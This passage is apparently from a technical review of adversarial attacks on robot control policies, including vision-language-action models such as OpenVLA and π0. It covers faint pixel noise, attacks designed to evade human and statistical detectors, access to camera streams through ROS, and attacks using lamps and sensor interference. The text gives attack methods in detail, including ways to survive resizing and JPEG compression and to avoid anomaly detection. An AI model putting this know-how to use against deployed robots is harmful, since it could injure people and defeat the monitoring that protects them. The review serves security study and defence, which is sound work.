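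Comparing computed with random noise is much more reliable than ranking models or attacks from the other rows, because the budget, model and tasks stay the same. π0.5's higher success does not show that it is more robust than OpenVLA, since it was attacked with a quarter of the perturbation budget and performed only one task. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed access to less of the model than Dai and colleagues' did, but had to compute new noise for every image.

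## Would anyone notice the perturbation?

Most full-image attacks on robots cap the change to each pixel at between 1 and 16 grey levels, and papers often call the result imperceptible. This cap is easy to compute, but it is only a rough substitute for asking people what they can see. Whether someone would notice the noise also depends on the scene and on how the noise changes from frame to frame. Visibility matters only if someone is looking at the images.

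### The same noise on a tabletop and on cloth

Noise stands out when it is strong compared with the detail around it. On a plain tabletop, neighbouring pixels may differ by only two or three grey levels, so noise of eight levels gives the surface a visible grain. On woven cloth, neighbouring pixels differ by dozens of levels, so the same noise is much harder to see.

SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity between images, captures part of this effect. It compares the images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. If the noise is unrelated to the patch's content and leaves its average brightness unchanged, the formula simplifies to

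SSIM = (2v + c) / (2v + s + c)

Here v is the variance of the clean pixel values, s is the variance of the noise, and c is a constant (58.5 for 8-bit images with the usual settings). Suppose the tabletop's pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 and the cloth's have one of 30, and every pixel moves up or down by the full budget:

| Noise, grey levels | SSIM on the tabletop | SSIM on the cloth |
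|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| ±8 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| ±16 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

By this measure, noise of 16 levels on the cloth is closer to the original than noise of four levels on the tabletop.

Experiments show a similar spread. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks with the same budget of 24/255 on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. On the survival game Crafter, the attacks' average SSIM ranged from 0.48 to 0.97. Their own attack scored highest there, but only 0.57 on Pong.

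SSIM also doesn't always match what people see. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of altering the screen of the Atari game Freeway. One was to shift the image by what appears to be one pixel, which few people would notice without the original beside it. The shift gave an SSIM of 0.60, worse than the 0.75 for PGD noise of 15 grey levels. But the shift did better on LPIPS (0.07, against 0.17 for the noise), which compares images using the features of a trained network and equals 0 for identical images.

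Researchers' judgements of visibility don't agree either. Sun and colleagues call noise of 15/255 on a driving image "easily recognizable", while Wang and colleagues chose 24/255 as a good compromise between strength and stealth. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked OpenVLA, say in a caption that their full-image noise is easy to see, but they had amplified it for display. In the text, they also call it perceptible and describe the sparse version as almost imperceptible. They don't support either description with a test on people or a perceptual measure.

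A perturbation of one or two grey levels is probably imperceptible in almost any scene, and 8-bit storage would round away the Atari noise, which is a quarter of a level. It is doubtful that a perturbation of eight levels is imperceptible on plain surfaces, which are common in robot workspaces.

### Flicker

Noise that is hard to see in a still image may be obvious in a video. Suppose a pixel on a stationary object has a value of 100 and the budget is eight levels. An online attack could set it to 108 in one frame and 92 in the next, a jump of 16 levels even though nothing has moved. A universal perturbation doesn't flicker, but it stays fixed in the image while the camera moves, like dirt on the lens.

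Some online attacks don't flicker badly. If the attacker starts from zero noise on every frame and uses no random draws, two nearly identical frames will probably get similar patterns. DP-Attacker uses new random draws at each step, so its patterns may vary more.

Wang and colleagues measured the average change in the noise from one frame to the next, apparently in grey levels. On a simulated walking task, their four comparison attacks changed by 9 to 20 levels per frame. On Crafter, one of these attacks averaged 33.6 levels. If the noise at each pixel were set randomly to −24 or +24 in every frame, the average change would be only 24 levels, so the noise must often have reversed sign between frames.

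Their own attack reduced the change to 0.65 levels per frame on the walking task. The attacker computes 600 perturbations beforehand and extracts 32 patterns that account for most of their variation. While the agent runs, the attacker adjusts only the strength of each pattern, giving the previous frame's strengths a weight of three-quarters and the new ones one-quarter. Without this smoothing, the noise changed by 1.75 levels per frame and reduced the agent's reward by 26.8%, compared with 26.1% with smoothing. These are averages over five episodes, so the difference in damage may be chance, but the attacker clearly did not need strong flicker to do harm.

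A perturbation that flickers little can still visibly distort the frame. On Pong, the universal perturbation did not flicker, but its SSIM of 0.34 was the lowest of the six attacks.

### Who would be looking?

Many robots work without anyone watching their camera images, so an attacker may gain nothing by making the noise invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a particular set of limits on an attacker as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of where those limits would apply, preferably based on a real situation. For imperceptible noise, the example would need an attacker who can rewrite a robot's camera images and has a reason to keep the changes faint.

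Attackers who need the perturbation to be imperceptible are probably uncommon. Someone who can write to the camera stream is usually not limited to changes of eight grey levels and can change any pixel by any amount, replay an old frame or black out the image. If they only want an unattended robot to drop a box, they have little reason to make the altered image look identical to the original.

Invisibility is more valuable to an attacker if an operator watches the feed and can stop the robot, or if engineers review the recorded images after a failure. Engineers who see nothing wrong in the images may blame the policy, since policies also fail without an attack. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) add that detection can trigger a security response. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of attackers prioritizing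 stealth.

Whether an operator or engineer can see the noise also depends on where the attacker adds it. A policy often receives a smaller copy of the camera image. If the attacker alters only that copy, an operator watching the original feed sees a clean picture, however strong the noise is. An engineer checking the logs also sees clean images if the software saves each one before the attacker changes it.

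The robot's movements are much harder to hide than the noise. An operator who can't see the noise can still see an arm pushing steadily to one side, as under *SteerTrace*, or knocking objects over. Faint noise therefore does more to hide the cause of a failure than to hide the failure. It helps the attacker most when a single bad movement does the damage before anyone can react, or when the failure looks ordinary, as it might when a robot freezes.

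### Observations that do not fit together

Software can look for signs of an attack that people miss. One sign is a sequence of observations in which the robot's actions don't have their normal effects. For example, the gripper may stay put in the images after the robot has moved it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues built attacks that preserve this pattern. Their attacker solves

minimise the victim's expected reward, subject to KL(normal histories ‖ attacked histories) ≤ a chosen threshold

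A history is the sequence of observations and actions that the victim experiences. KL divergence measures how much the probability distribution of histories under attack differs from the normal one. If it is zero, no statistical test can distinguish an attacked history from a normal one better than guessing. A threshold on the divergence limits how unusual the whole sequence looks, rather than the size of each change as a pixel budget does.

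An attacker can hide an attack by changing what the victim sees less often. Suppose a system starts in state A one-third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. If the attacker always shows the wrong state, the victim sees A in two-thirds of runs and will eventually notice if it counts the starting states. Now suppose the attacker always shows B when the true state is A, but shows A only half the time when the true state is B. The victim then sees A in one-third of runs, as normal. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' version of this example, the hidden attack lowers the victim's average reward from 1 to 1/6, while always showing the wrong state lowers it to zero.

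They tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The victim used a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At the larger of two budgets, the detector flagged conventional attacks in 96–100% of runs, but it flagged attacks designed to avoid it in less than 4%. At the smaller budget, a quarter of the size, it still flagged conventional attacks in 76–100% of runs.

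Making the attack stealthy weakened it slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. On the pole-balancing task, a conventional attack cut the reward from 500 to 9, and the stealthy one cut it to 11. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the conventional attack cut the reward from about 2,595 to −1,644, but the stealthy one cut it only to −241.

The team also showed graduate-level students short videos of two of the tasks and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students judged 34% of the unattacked videos to be different, compared with 32% under the stealthy attack and 81% and 83% under two conventional attacks. According to the paper, ten people took part, but the percentages for each task fit nine people watching six videos per condition. With so few participants and so many false alarms, the result can't establish that people are unable to detect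 the stealthy attack.

These results apply only indirectly to camera noise, because the observations were short lists of numbers and the students judged movement, not faint changes to pixels. Full-image noise doesn't change where the gripper appears in the picture, so a detector that checks the positions of objects might find nothing wrong unless it also examines the pixels.

### Changing what the image shows

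Sun and colleagues argue that attacks with a pixel limit are also weak because they barely alter an image's meaning. In a driving image with noise of 15/255, the pedestrians at a crossing are still visible in the same places. A defence that uses recent frames to reconstruct the true image can therefore remove much of the noise. Sun and colleagues conclude that such defences look strong partly because the attacks are weak in this way.

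Their alternative, SHIFT, replaces the image with a realistic false one. The attacker trains a diffusion model to generate the next frame from previous ones. As the model removes noise from the frame, the attacker steers it towards an image that will make the victim choose a bad action. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, keeps the result realistic. One version, SHIFT-O, continues the true sequence of frames and might delete a pedestrian from the crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, continues the false sequence the victim has seen and might show the car already past the crossing.

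The table gives the results of attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. DP-DQN is a policy that reconstructs the true image with a diffusion model. An ordinary policy scores 34.1 without an attack. The MinBest attack lowers the policy's preference for its best action. The last column gives the results from two automatic detectors, which were the same in every case shown.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | SSIM | Detected |
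|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 | No |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 | Yes |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 30.2 | 3.7% | 0.997 | Yes |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% | 0.656 | Yes |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 | No |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 | No |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 | No |

Raising the PGD budget from 1 to 15 grey levels made the noise easier to see and detect but did almost no extra damage. SHIFT did much more damage than PGD at 15 levels, and its images were closer to the originals. SSIM can be misleading, because deleting a small car or pedestrian changes few pixels but can completely change the meaning of the scene.

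Human and statistical detection clearly differ, since both detectors caught MinBest noise of one grey level, which is almost certainly invisible to people. The detectors compare each frame with the previous one and raise an alarm if the differences are unusual for several frames in a row or build up over time. Their results are hard to interpret, though, because the average difference between frames was almost the same for MinBest at 1/255, which they caught, and SHIFT-O, which they missed. They may have responded to runs of unusual frames that the averages do not show, but Sun and colleagues report only whether each attack was detected.

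On Pong, the contrast between the two kinds of attack was even greater. PGD noise of one grey level cut an undefended policy's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. With a defence that reconstructs the image, the policy scored 20.8 under PGD, but −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. In the AirSim driving simulator, an ordinary policy scored 40.3 without an attack, while two policies with this kind of defence scored about 5 and 6 under SHIFT-I.

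SHIFT was less effective against some defences. Sun and colleagues say it cuts rewards by more than half in various environments, but on Freeway, two policies trained to resist noise lost at most about 43% of what the ordinary policy scored without an attack.

These experiments support the claim that some defences benefit from the limits on what faint noise can do. But they don't show that an attack must change an image's meaning to be effective, since a change of one grey level was enough to ruin the undefended Pong policy. The robot policies in the main full-image experiments were also undefended.

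SHIFT may also be easier to notice in the real world. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who suddenly disappears can break the continuity between frames, and that a single true image can expose SHIFT-I's imagined sequence. They tested neither version on a robot arm. An arm often has several cameras and readings of its own position, so an image showing the gripper in the wrong place would have to match all of them. Faint noise avoids this problem because the gripper still appears in its true position.

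## How could an attacker alter every pixel the robot sees?

The full-image attacks in simulation edit image data directly, because nothing placed in the scene can set every pixel separately. To do the same on a real robot, an attacker needs access to the image data before it reaches the policy. They could also change the whole image by using light or interfering with the camera, but those changes are much coarser.

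### Between the camera and the policy

An attacker who controls any device, program or link that carries the image from the camera to the policy could in principle change the whole frame. The camera's sensor turns light into numbers and sends them to a computer. A driver program receives each frame and passes it to the robot's middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. Another program resizes the frame before the policy reads it. If the policy runs on a server elsewhere, the frame also crosses a network.

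Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a type of middleware. Its designers built it for research, and the original version does not check who sent a message. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) attacked a simulated assembly line with six industrial arms, set up according to official security recommendations. They assumed that the attacker had already reached a machine inside the company's network. All four groups of attacks compromised the ROS network, and all but one gave the team control of most, but not all, of the robots. One attack put the team's computer between two others, where it could alter or replay the messages they exchanged.

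ROS 2, the successor to ROS, offers authentication and encryption. But in *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) falsified both camera images and motor commands on a real robot arm with these protections on. Their attack started from a foothold in the robot's own software.

Humanoid robots have similar weaknesses. In *SoK*, a review of 89 security studies, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) report that Pepper, SoftBank's social robot, sent camera images and sound over Wi-Fi without encryption. One of its software interfaces also let anyone use the cameras or disable safety functions without logging in. They cite a survey that found over 100 ROS systems exposed on the public internet, where outsiders could control the robots remotely. But they know of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

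Most of the camera findings about Pepper concern reading images, but a full-image attack requires altering them. Missing encryption lets an outsider watch the stream, but to change what the policy receives, the attacker must also get the robot to accept an altered frame. This is easier if no program checks where frames come from. An online attacker must also read each frame before altering it.

### What resizing, cropping and compression do to the noise

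Policies often read a smaller image than the camera records. For example, in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) padded and resized camera frames to 512 by 512 pixels for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and to 224 by 224 for π0.5. An attacker who adds noise before this step has to account for how resizing changes the noise.

Suppose a camera records 640 by 480 pixels and the software shrinks the frame to a width of 224 by averaging, so each new pixel combines about eight original ones. If noise randomly raises or lowers each original pixel by eight grey levels, the changes partly cancel and the new pixel typically shifts by only 2.8 levels. But if the attacker shifts all the pixels in a small block the same way, the new pixel shifts by the full eight. An attacker who knows the resizing method can therefore compute the noise for the small image and enlarge it to fit the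 camera frame with little loss of strength.

An attacker who edits the camera frame can't change the padding that the software adds later. The shrunken frame in this example is 168 pixels high, so the software adds 56 blank rows to make it square. Those rows make up a quarter of the policy's input, and an attacker can change them by editing the final image instead.

Cropping removes the noise near the edges and leaves the rest unchanged. Varying the crop's position weakens the attack more, because a fixed pattern then ends up a few pixels from where the attacker intended. Neighbouring pixels in computed noise often change in opposite directions, so even a one-pixel shift may spoil a fine pattern. Broad patches of light and dark are less affected by the shift, and the attacker can also optimise the pattern over many crop positions.

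JPEG compression removes fine noise by rounding. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At a quality setting of 75, the step for brightness is usually 8 for the even tone and 50 for the finest pattern. Random noise of eight grey levels typically changes each strength by about 8. On a plain surface, a change that small in the finest pattern rounds to zero. But brightening the whole block by eight levels changes the strength of the even tone by 64, which is exactly eight steps, so rounding preserves the whole change.

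These processing steps tend to weaken fine noise more than broad changes in tone. They matter less in the usual simulations. In Kalra and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the simulated cameras already produced 84-by-84-pixel images. On a real robot, the attacker can avoid these steps by editing the frame just before the policy reads it, but this requires access to the computer that runs the policy.

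### Why use faint noise at all?

An attacker who can rewrite the camera stream usually has stronger options than faint noise, such as inserting an object that isn't there. Wang and colleagues, who test whether camera images match the robot's joint readings, added a clearly visible false second robot arm to the view in simulation. OpenVLA then succeeded in 1–7% of runs across the four LIBERO suites, and π0 in 25–61%.

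The attacker may not need the images either. The weaknesses in ROS and in Pepper's software exposed commands as well as cameras, and the attack by Shen and colleagues reached both on a robot with the newer protections. An attacker who can command the motors can choose the movement directly, without the policy's weights, gradients or training data.

Faint noise is therefore an attacker's best option only if they can't reach the motor commands and a cruder change to the image would be noticed. Most studies of full-image attacks assume that the attacker can't reach the motor commands. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its attacker changes only the image and doesn't issue robot commands or modify the controller.

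This condition can hold if images and commands travel by separate routes. A ceiling camera might send images over an office network while the motor commands stay on a closed cable inside the robot. If a remote server runs the policy, the operator might authenticate the actions it returns but leave the video it receives unprotected. These arrangements are plausible, but commands can also be vulnerable. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on remote surgery in which researchers intercepted the surgeon's commands because the protocol did not authenticate them.

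The second condition can hold because two simple checks catch crude tampering but not faint noise. A real camera's frames always differ slightly, so exact repetition reveals a frozen image. A replayed frame may also show the arm in a position that doesn't match its joint readings.

Full-image noise is also useful as a stress test, even if nobody ever mounts the attack. If a policy withstands the worst possible noise of eight grey levels, it also withstands every other change within that limit, whatever causes it. The guarantee is narrow, though, because an ordinary change in lighting can move most pixels by far more than eight levels. Failing to find harmful noise also doesn't prove that none exists.

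Watanabe and colleagues point out that leading VLAs can fall from at least 90% success to almost zero when the task or the positions of objects change slightly. If a model is that fragile, a successful attack may show only that it generalises poorly. A worst-case noise test is more informative for a policy that has already passed ordinary tests of lighting and layout.

Which side is right depends on the deployment:

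| Deployment | How the argument applies |
|---|---|
| Cameras, policy and motor control share one compromised computer or unprotected network | The objection holds: the attacker can command the motors |
| Commands are protected, but nobody and no program checks the images | Altered images are a threat, but the attacker has no need to make the changes faint |
| Commands are protected, and a person or program checks the images | Faint noise may be the attacker's best remaining option |
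| Engineers are testing a policy before release | The noise is useful as a worst-case test, even if an attacker could never insert it |

Remote surgery could fit the third row if hospitals protect the command link, because a surgeon watches the video throughout. An unattended warehouse arm more likely fits one of the first two rows.

### Digital noise on a real surgical robot

Jin and colleagues tested full-image attacks on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. They used software to add the perturbations to the camera images, simulating an attacker who injects them into the video stream as it crosses a network. They did not use a lamp, filter or projector to change the scene.

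The robot did two surgical subtasks on soft artificial tissue models called phantoms. In debridement, it picked up a piece of foam representing dead tissue and moved it to a container. In suturing, it pushed a needle into a raised wound. The team used 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing to train three kinds of policy: a diffusion policy, π0, and the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of future actions at once. Each policy received a 224 by 224 colour image from one mounted camera and the arm's position.

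The attacker had the policy's weights and training data. The team ran both untargeted ("disruptive") and targeted ("steering") attacks, and computed each type in three ways: a universal perturbation, PGD on each new image, and their own temporal photometric attack, which imitates changes in lighting.

For the photometric attack, the team trained a small network to produce a new change Δ for each image i, using the objective

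minimise attack loss + λ × ‖(i + Δ) − T(i)‖²

T(i) is the clean image with its brightness, contrast or gamma (which mainly lightens or darkens the middle tones) adjusted to match the attacked image as closely as possible. The second term penalises only the part of the change that such an adjustment can't reproduce, and doesn't limit how much any single pixel changes. For example, brightening an image by 20% moves a pixel from grey level 150 to 180 without any penalty. The attack can therefore change pixels much more than the usual faint noise does, but neighbouring pixels mostly change together.

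The table shows success rates in per cent for ACT, the diffusion policy and π0, in that order. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Condition | Debridement | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 / 90 / 70 | 60 / 70 / 50 |
| Random noise | 90 / 80 / 60 | 50 / 70 / 50 |
| Universal, disruptive | 60 / 50 / 0 | 10 / 30 / 20 |
| PGD, disruptive | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Photometric, disruptive | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
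| Universal, steering | 80 / 50 / 30 | 0 / 30 / 10 |
| PGD, steering | 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Photometric, steering | 10 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The study's main result, an average fall of 61% in success, is a fall of 61 percentage points, from 72% to 11%, so the attacks prevented about 85% of the successes. The study included 620 physical trials, but some of these had no attack, used random noise, or tested defences or transferred attacks. The table covers 480 of the trials. The text gives π0's average loss under disruptive attacks as 67%, but the tabulated results give 57 percentage points.

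With only ten trials per condition, each individual result is imprecise. A policy that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of nearly 30%. The combined results, however, are good evidence that digitally inserted noise can defeat policies on a physical robot as well as in simulation. Under PGD and the photometric attack, the policies succeeded in 3 of 240 trials, compared with 43 of 60 without an attack and 40 of 60 with random noise. The universal perturbation was weaker, with 37 successes in 120 trials.

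Jin and colleagues give no numerical value for the pixel limit, so nobody can compare their budget directly with 8/255. They do report SSIM scores of 0.90 to 0.97 for the universal and PGD images. By the simplified formula in the previous section, a score of 0.95 would fit noise of about two grey levels on a plain tabletop or about ten on textured cloth. The photometric images scored lower, at 0.68 to 0.95, as expected when the tone of the whole picture changes.

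The steering attacks usually ruined the task without controlling the movement well. The team measured the change in the target joint's movement in the chosen direction, as a percentage of its original movement. PGD produced changes of −1.1% to 0.8%, so it sometimes pushed the joint the wrong way. The photometric attack did better, at 0.2% to 4.6% per step, and these small pushes can add up over a run. Tissue resistance may explain why the pushes were smaller in suturing than in debridement.

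ACT and π0 tended to fail by overshooting abruptly near the start. The diffusion policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at a bad angle, which sometimes snapped the needle.

To find out how quickly people notice an attack, the team showed recordings of debridement under disruptive attacks to nine students from its own laboratory. The students pressed a key when they saw anything abnormal.

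| Attack | Average time to notice | Arm's distance from its normal path |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.8 seconds | 12.1 mm |
| Photometric | 5.2 seconds | 43.4 mm |
| Universal | 6.3 seconds | 11.7 mm |

The students noticed the PGD attack fastest because computing its noise visibly slowed the video. With the other two attacks, they tended to react after the gripper drifted away or missed its grasp, so the robot's movement probably alerted them more than the altered image did. The team calls this an informal experiment. The students knew to look for problems, so a surgeon with other things to watch might take longer to notice an attack. A 12 mm deviation could do serious harm in surgery.

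The study also tested JPEG compression at quality 75, using ACT on debridement. The policy's success rose from 60% to 80% under the universal perturbation and from 0% to 30% under PGD, but stayed at 0% under the photometric attack. This is consistent with JPEG removing fine noise and keeping broad changes in tone. But with only ten trials per condition, both improvements could be due to chance, so the claim that compression almost fully counters the universal perturbation is too strong. The attacker also did not adapt the attacks to the compression.

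Jin and colleagues describe the work as theoretical, because hospitals don't yet use such policies and the main experiments give the attacker the policy's weights. They tested attackers with less knowledge only by reusing perturbations across policies and tasks. When they applied perturbations designed for ACT to π0 in suturing, the photometric attack still disrupted the task, but the universal one transferred poorly. Neither attack transferred well from debridement to suturing. The study doesn't show that an attacker could break into a working telesurgery link, because the team supplied that access themselves.

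### Changing the light

An attacker who can't edit the data can try to change the light that reaches the camera. Reproducing computed noise this way would be very difficult, because a projector can only add light and would have to keep its pattern lined up with the camera's pixels, even as a camera on the robot's wrist moves. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of embodied agents that physical attacks must also survive changes in viewing angle, distance and automatic exposure. Automatic exposure can cancel part of a uniform change in brightness.

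A coloured lamp avoids these problems because it doesn't need to control individual pixels. Watanabe and colleagues searched for the most harmful spotlight by varying six numbers: the light's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. Adding noise to a 224 by 224 colour image means choosing 150,528 values. They ran the policy under different lights in simulation, measured how far the arm strayed and whether the task failed, and used the results, without gradients, to choose new settings. The search took 300 trials and 4 to 14 hours per task suite on one graphics card.

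In simulation, random spotlights reduced SmolVLA's success rate on the three suites from 81%, 89% and 58% to 15%, 8% and 22%. The best spotlight found by optimisation reduced it to zero on all three. Most of the drop therefore came from putting an unfamiliar coloured light in the scene, and the rest came from optimising that light.

The team then used a programmable lamp on a small physical arm with two cameras, leaving automatic exposure and white balance on. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball in a black bin. In the other, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball according to the instruction.

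| Policy and task | Normal light | Spotlight | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, one ball | 67.5% | 0% | 40 |
| π0.5, one ball | 77.5% | 25.0% | 40 |
| SmolVLA, choice of colour | 78.8% | 21.3% | 80 |
| π0.5, choice of colour | 47.5% | 18.8% | 80 |

Shining a coloured spotlight on the workspace is a physical attack that can affect much of the image without access to the robot's software. It is black-box in that the attacker doesn't use the weights, but they still have to run a policy many times. For the real arm, the team also tried several lights in the workspace and kept the most effective one. The policies had learned the one-ball task from only 50 demonstrations, without artificial lighting changes, which may have made them especially fragile. Anyone in the room could also easily see the spotlight.

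Other studies reach similar conclusions about light, but only in simulation. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) modelled a soft-edged spot of light and searched for its worst position, size and strength. OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO rose from 23.5% to about 38% with random settings and 63% with the worst ones. They argue that pixel-level attacks often work poorly in real settings, whereas a simulated light has a direct physical counterpart. Their simulated tests don't show how well a harmful setting would carry over to a real lamp.

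The word "physical" is also used for tests run entirely in software. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) treats blur, random noise and brightness changes as physical threats to VLAs, but defines them as formulas applied to the image. Its brightness test multiplies the pixel values by a factor between 0 and 2. Such a test can show whether a policy tolerates a darker picture, but not whether an attacker could produce that picture through a real camera.

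### Films on the lens

A translucent film or sticker on the lens affects every frame and requires no access to the robot's software. It sits so close to the lens that it is far out of focus, and its fine details blur into soft patches of colour. An attacker could optimise the colour and position of those patches, but couldn't choose each pixel. The result would be closer to a fixed, broad universal perturbation than to the fine noise in the simulations.

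The attacker also has to touch the camera. *GhostImage* (2020), which describes a way to attack image classifiers with light from a distance, treats that as a serious limitation because lenses are generally hard to reach. The lens is easier to reach on a service robot in a public place than on an arm behind a factory fence. A wrist camera may be easier to reach than one on the ceiling, but maintenance staff may also be more likely to notice a film on it.

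### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can also make a camera produce a false image by interfering with its electronics or moving parts. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six such attacks on cameras, including some that use light, and two on microphones in *Phantom Menace*. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can't edit digital images, but can aim signals at the sensors and switch those signals on and off at will.

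The team simulated each attack at three strengths, based on recordings or published descriptions of how it changes a camera's output. They then used the most effective settings from simulation on a real robot. The table gives the weakest and strongest simulated settings.

| Source of interference | Effect on the image | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Laser aimed at the camera | Glare that saturates the sensor | Pattern weight 0.1 to 0.9 |
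| Projector | A false picture over the real one | Pattern weight 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Modulated laser | Coloured stripes | Pattern weight 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Electromagnetic signal | Purple stripes | 8 to 16 stripes |
| Electromagnetic signal | Parts of different frames joined together | Truncation ratio 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Ultrasound | Blur, caused by misleading the camera's image stabiliser | Standard deviation 5 to 20 |

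These changes are generally much larger than the pixel noise in the digital attacks. For example, where the recorded laser pattern is white, adding it at the weakest setting, a weight of 0.1, raises the pixel by about 25 grey levels, which is three times a budget of 8/255. Glare and blur can cover the whole image, but stripes and badly joined frames leave some regions intact, so not all six are full-image attacks.

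Lu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, its faster variant OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and a π0 variant on the four LIBERO suites. They report serious vulnerabilities that varied by task, model and kind of interference. For the physical tests, they used a Franka arm with one camera facing the table and another on its gripper, and fine-tuned the models on an hour of block pick-and-place demonstrations. They say the physical attacks confirmed the simulation results.

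*Phantom Menace* is evidence that an attacker can disturb a robot's view without access to its weights or software, but not that they can deliver computed, imperceptible noise through the sensor. The attacker also needs suitable equipment close enough to affect the camera, and some attacks work only on certain camera designs. Ultrasound, for instance, works only if the camera has a stabiliser that the sound can interfere with.

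*See No Evil* (2025) comes closer to combining sensor interference with computed noise. It attacks systems that track objects in video from a written description, using either faint digital noise across the whole frame or physical interference from sound or electromagnetic signals. For the physical attacks, the attacker needs the model's weights and a mathematical model of how the camera responds to each signal. They can then work backwards from a harmful image to a signal that should produce something like it. The camera limits which images are possible, since sound causes blur and electromagnetic signals cause patterned noise. Because the targets were tracking systems, the study doesn't show whether the method would work on a policy that controls a robot.

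## How fast and how often must the perturbation be computed?

An attacker who can rewrite a robot's camera images must also have the perturbation ready before the policy reads them. This requirement is easy to miss in simulated experiments, because a simulator can pause for as long as the attack takes, while a physical robot and the objects around it keep moving. Among online attacks on robot policies, those with published timings would probably be too slow for a robot running at normal speed. A universal perturbation takes almost no time to add.

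### How long does the attacker have?

Researchers studied this limit on Atari games before anyone attacked diffusion policies. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, defined the time available to an online attacker as

time available = time between images − time the policy needs to respond

At 60 frames per second, an attacker has about 16 milliseconds to compute a new perturbation for each frame. In Pong, the one-step fast gradient sign method took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds. An attack by Xiao and colleagues, which averages gradients over the opening of each game, took five to seven seconds. If the game kept running, the policy would make about 102 decisions before that perturbation was ready.

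Robot policies are usually queried less often, but attacks on them need far more computation. DP-Attacker took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds per observation on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Chen and colleagues don't report the control rate or how many actions the robot executes from each chunk, but other studies allow an estimate. Patil and colleagues used policies from the same release and executed eight actions per observation by default. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran manipulation tasks built on the same simulation software at 20 actions per second. At that rate, eight actions last 0.4 seconds.

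Zhang and colleagues, who attacked OpenVLA's image encoders, report that each gradient step takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so six steps take about 0.36 seconds. They computed new noise at every control step. At 20 control steps per second, an attacker would have 0.05 seconds to do this, which is less than a single gradient step takes.

| Attack | Computing time | Time available | Ratio |
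|---|---|---|---|
| One-step noise, Pong | 0.0013–0.0021 s | 0.016 s | about 0.1 |
| DP-Attacker, targeted | 1.3 s | 0.4 s (estimate) | 3.3 |
| DP-Attacker, untargeted | 1.8 s | 0.4 s (estimate) | 4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, six steps | 0.36 s | 0.05 s (estimate) | 7.2 |

The robot estimates favor the attacker because they ignore the policy's own computing time. But a large model may be too slow to produce 20 actions per second on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues' attack could keep up if the robot needed fewer than about three actions per second.

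An attacker who can't compute the noise in time can delay each image until the noise is ready. With the targeted DP-Attacker, the arm would then repeatedly move for 0.4 seconds and stand still for 1.3 seconds. A 20-second task has 50 queries, so the attack would add 65 seconds. An operator would probably notice the delay, as the students in Jin and colleagues' surgical experiment did when per-image PGD slowed the video.

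Taking fewer gradient steps is faster but weakens the attack. About 11 steps of the untargeted DP-Attacker fit into 0.4 seconds, but against a 10-step attack the transformer policy still completed the Lift task in 94% of runs. A graphics card four or five times faster would remove the delay for these small policies, but the attacker would need to keep it close enough to the robot for images to make the round trip in time.

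### What happens if the noise is late?

The attacker can also let the robot run normally and add whatever noise is ready. Suppose the policy reads an image every 0.4 seconds and the noise takes 1.8 seconds to compute. The first five images pass unaltered. The attacker adds the noise computed from the first image to the sixth, two seconds later, and keeps using it until the next pattern is ready, so the policy receives noise up to 3.6 seconds old.

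An old perturbation was computed for an earlier image than the one it is applied to. With a fixed camera, much of the background stays in the same place, so part of the pattern may still work. A moving wrist camera shifts the whole view, so the perturbation probably loses more of its effect.

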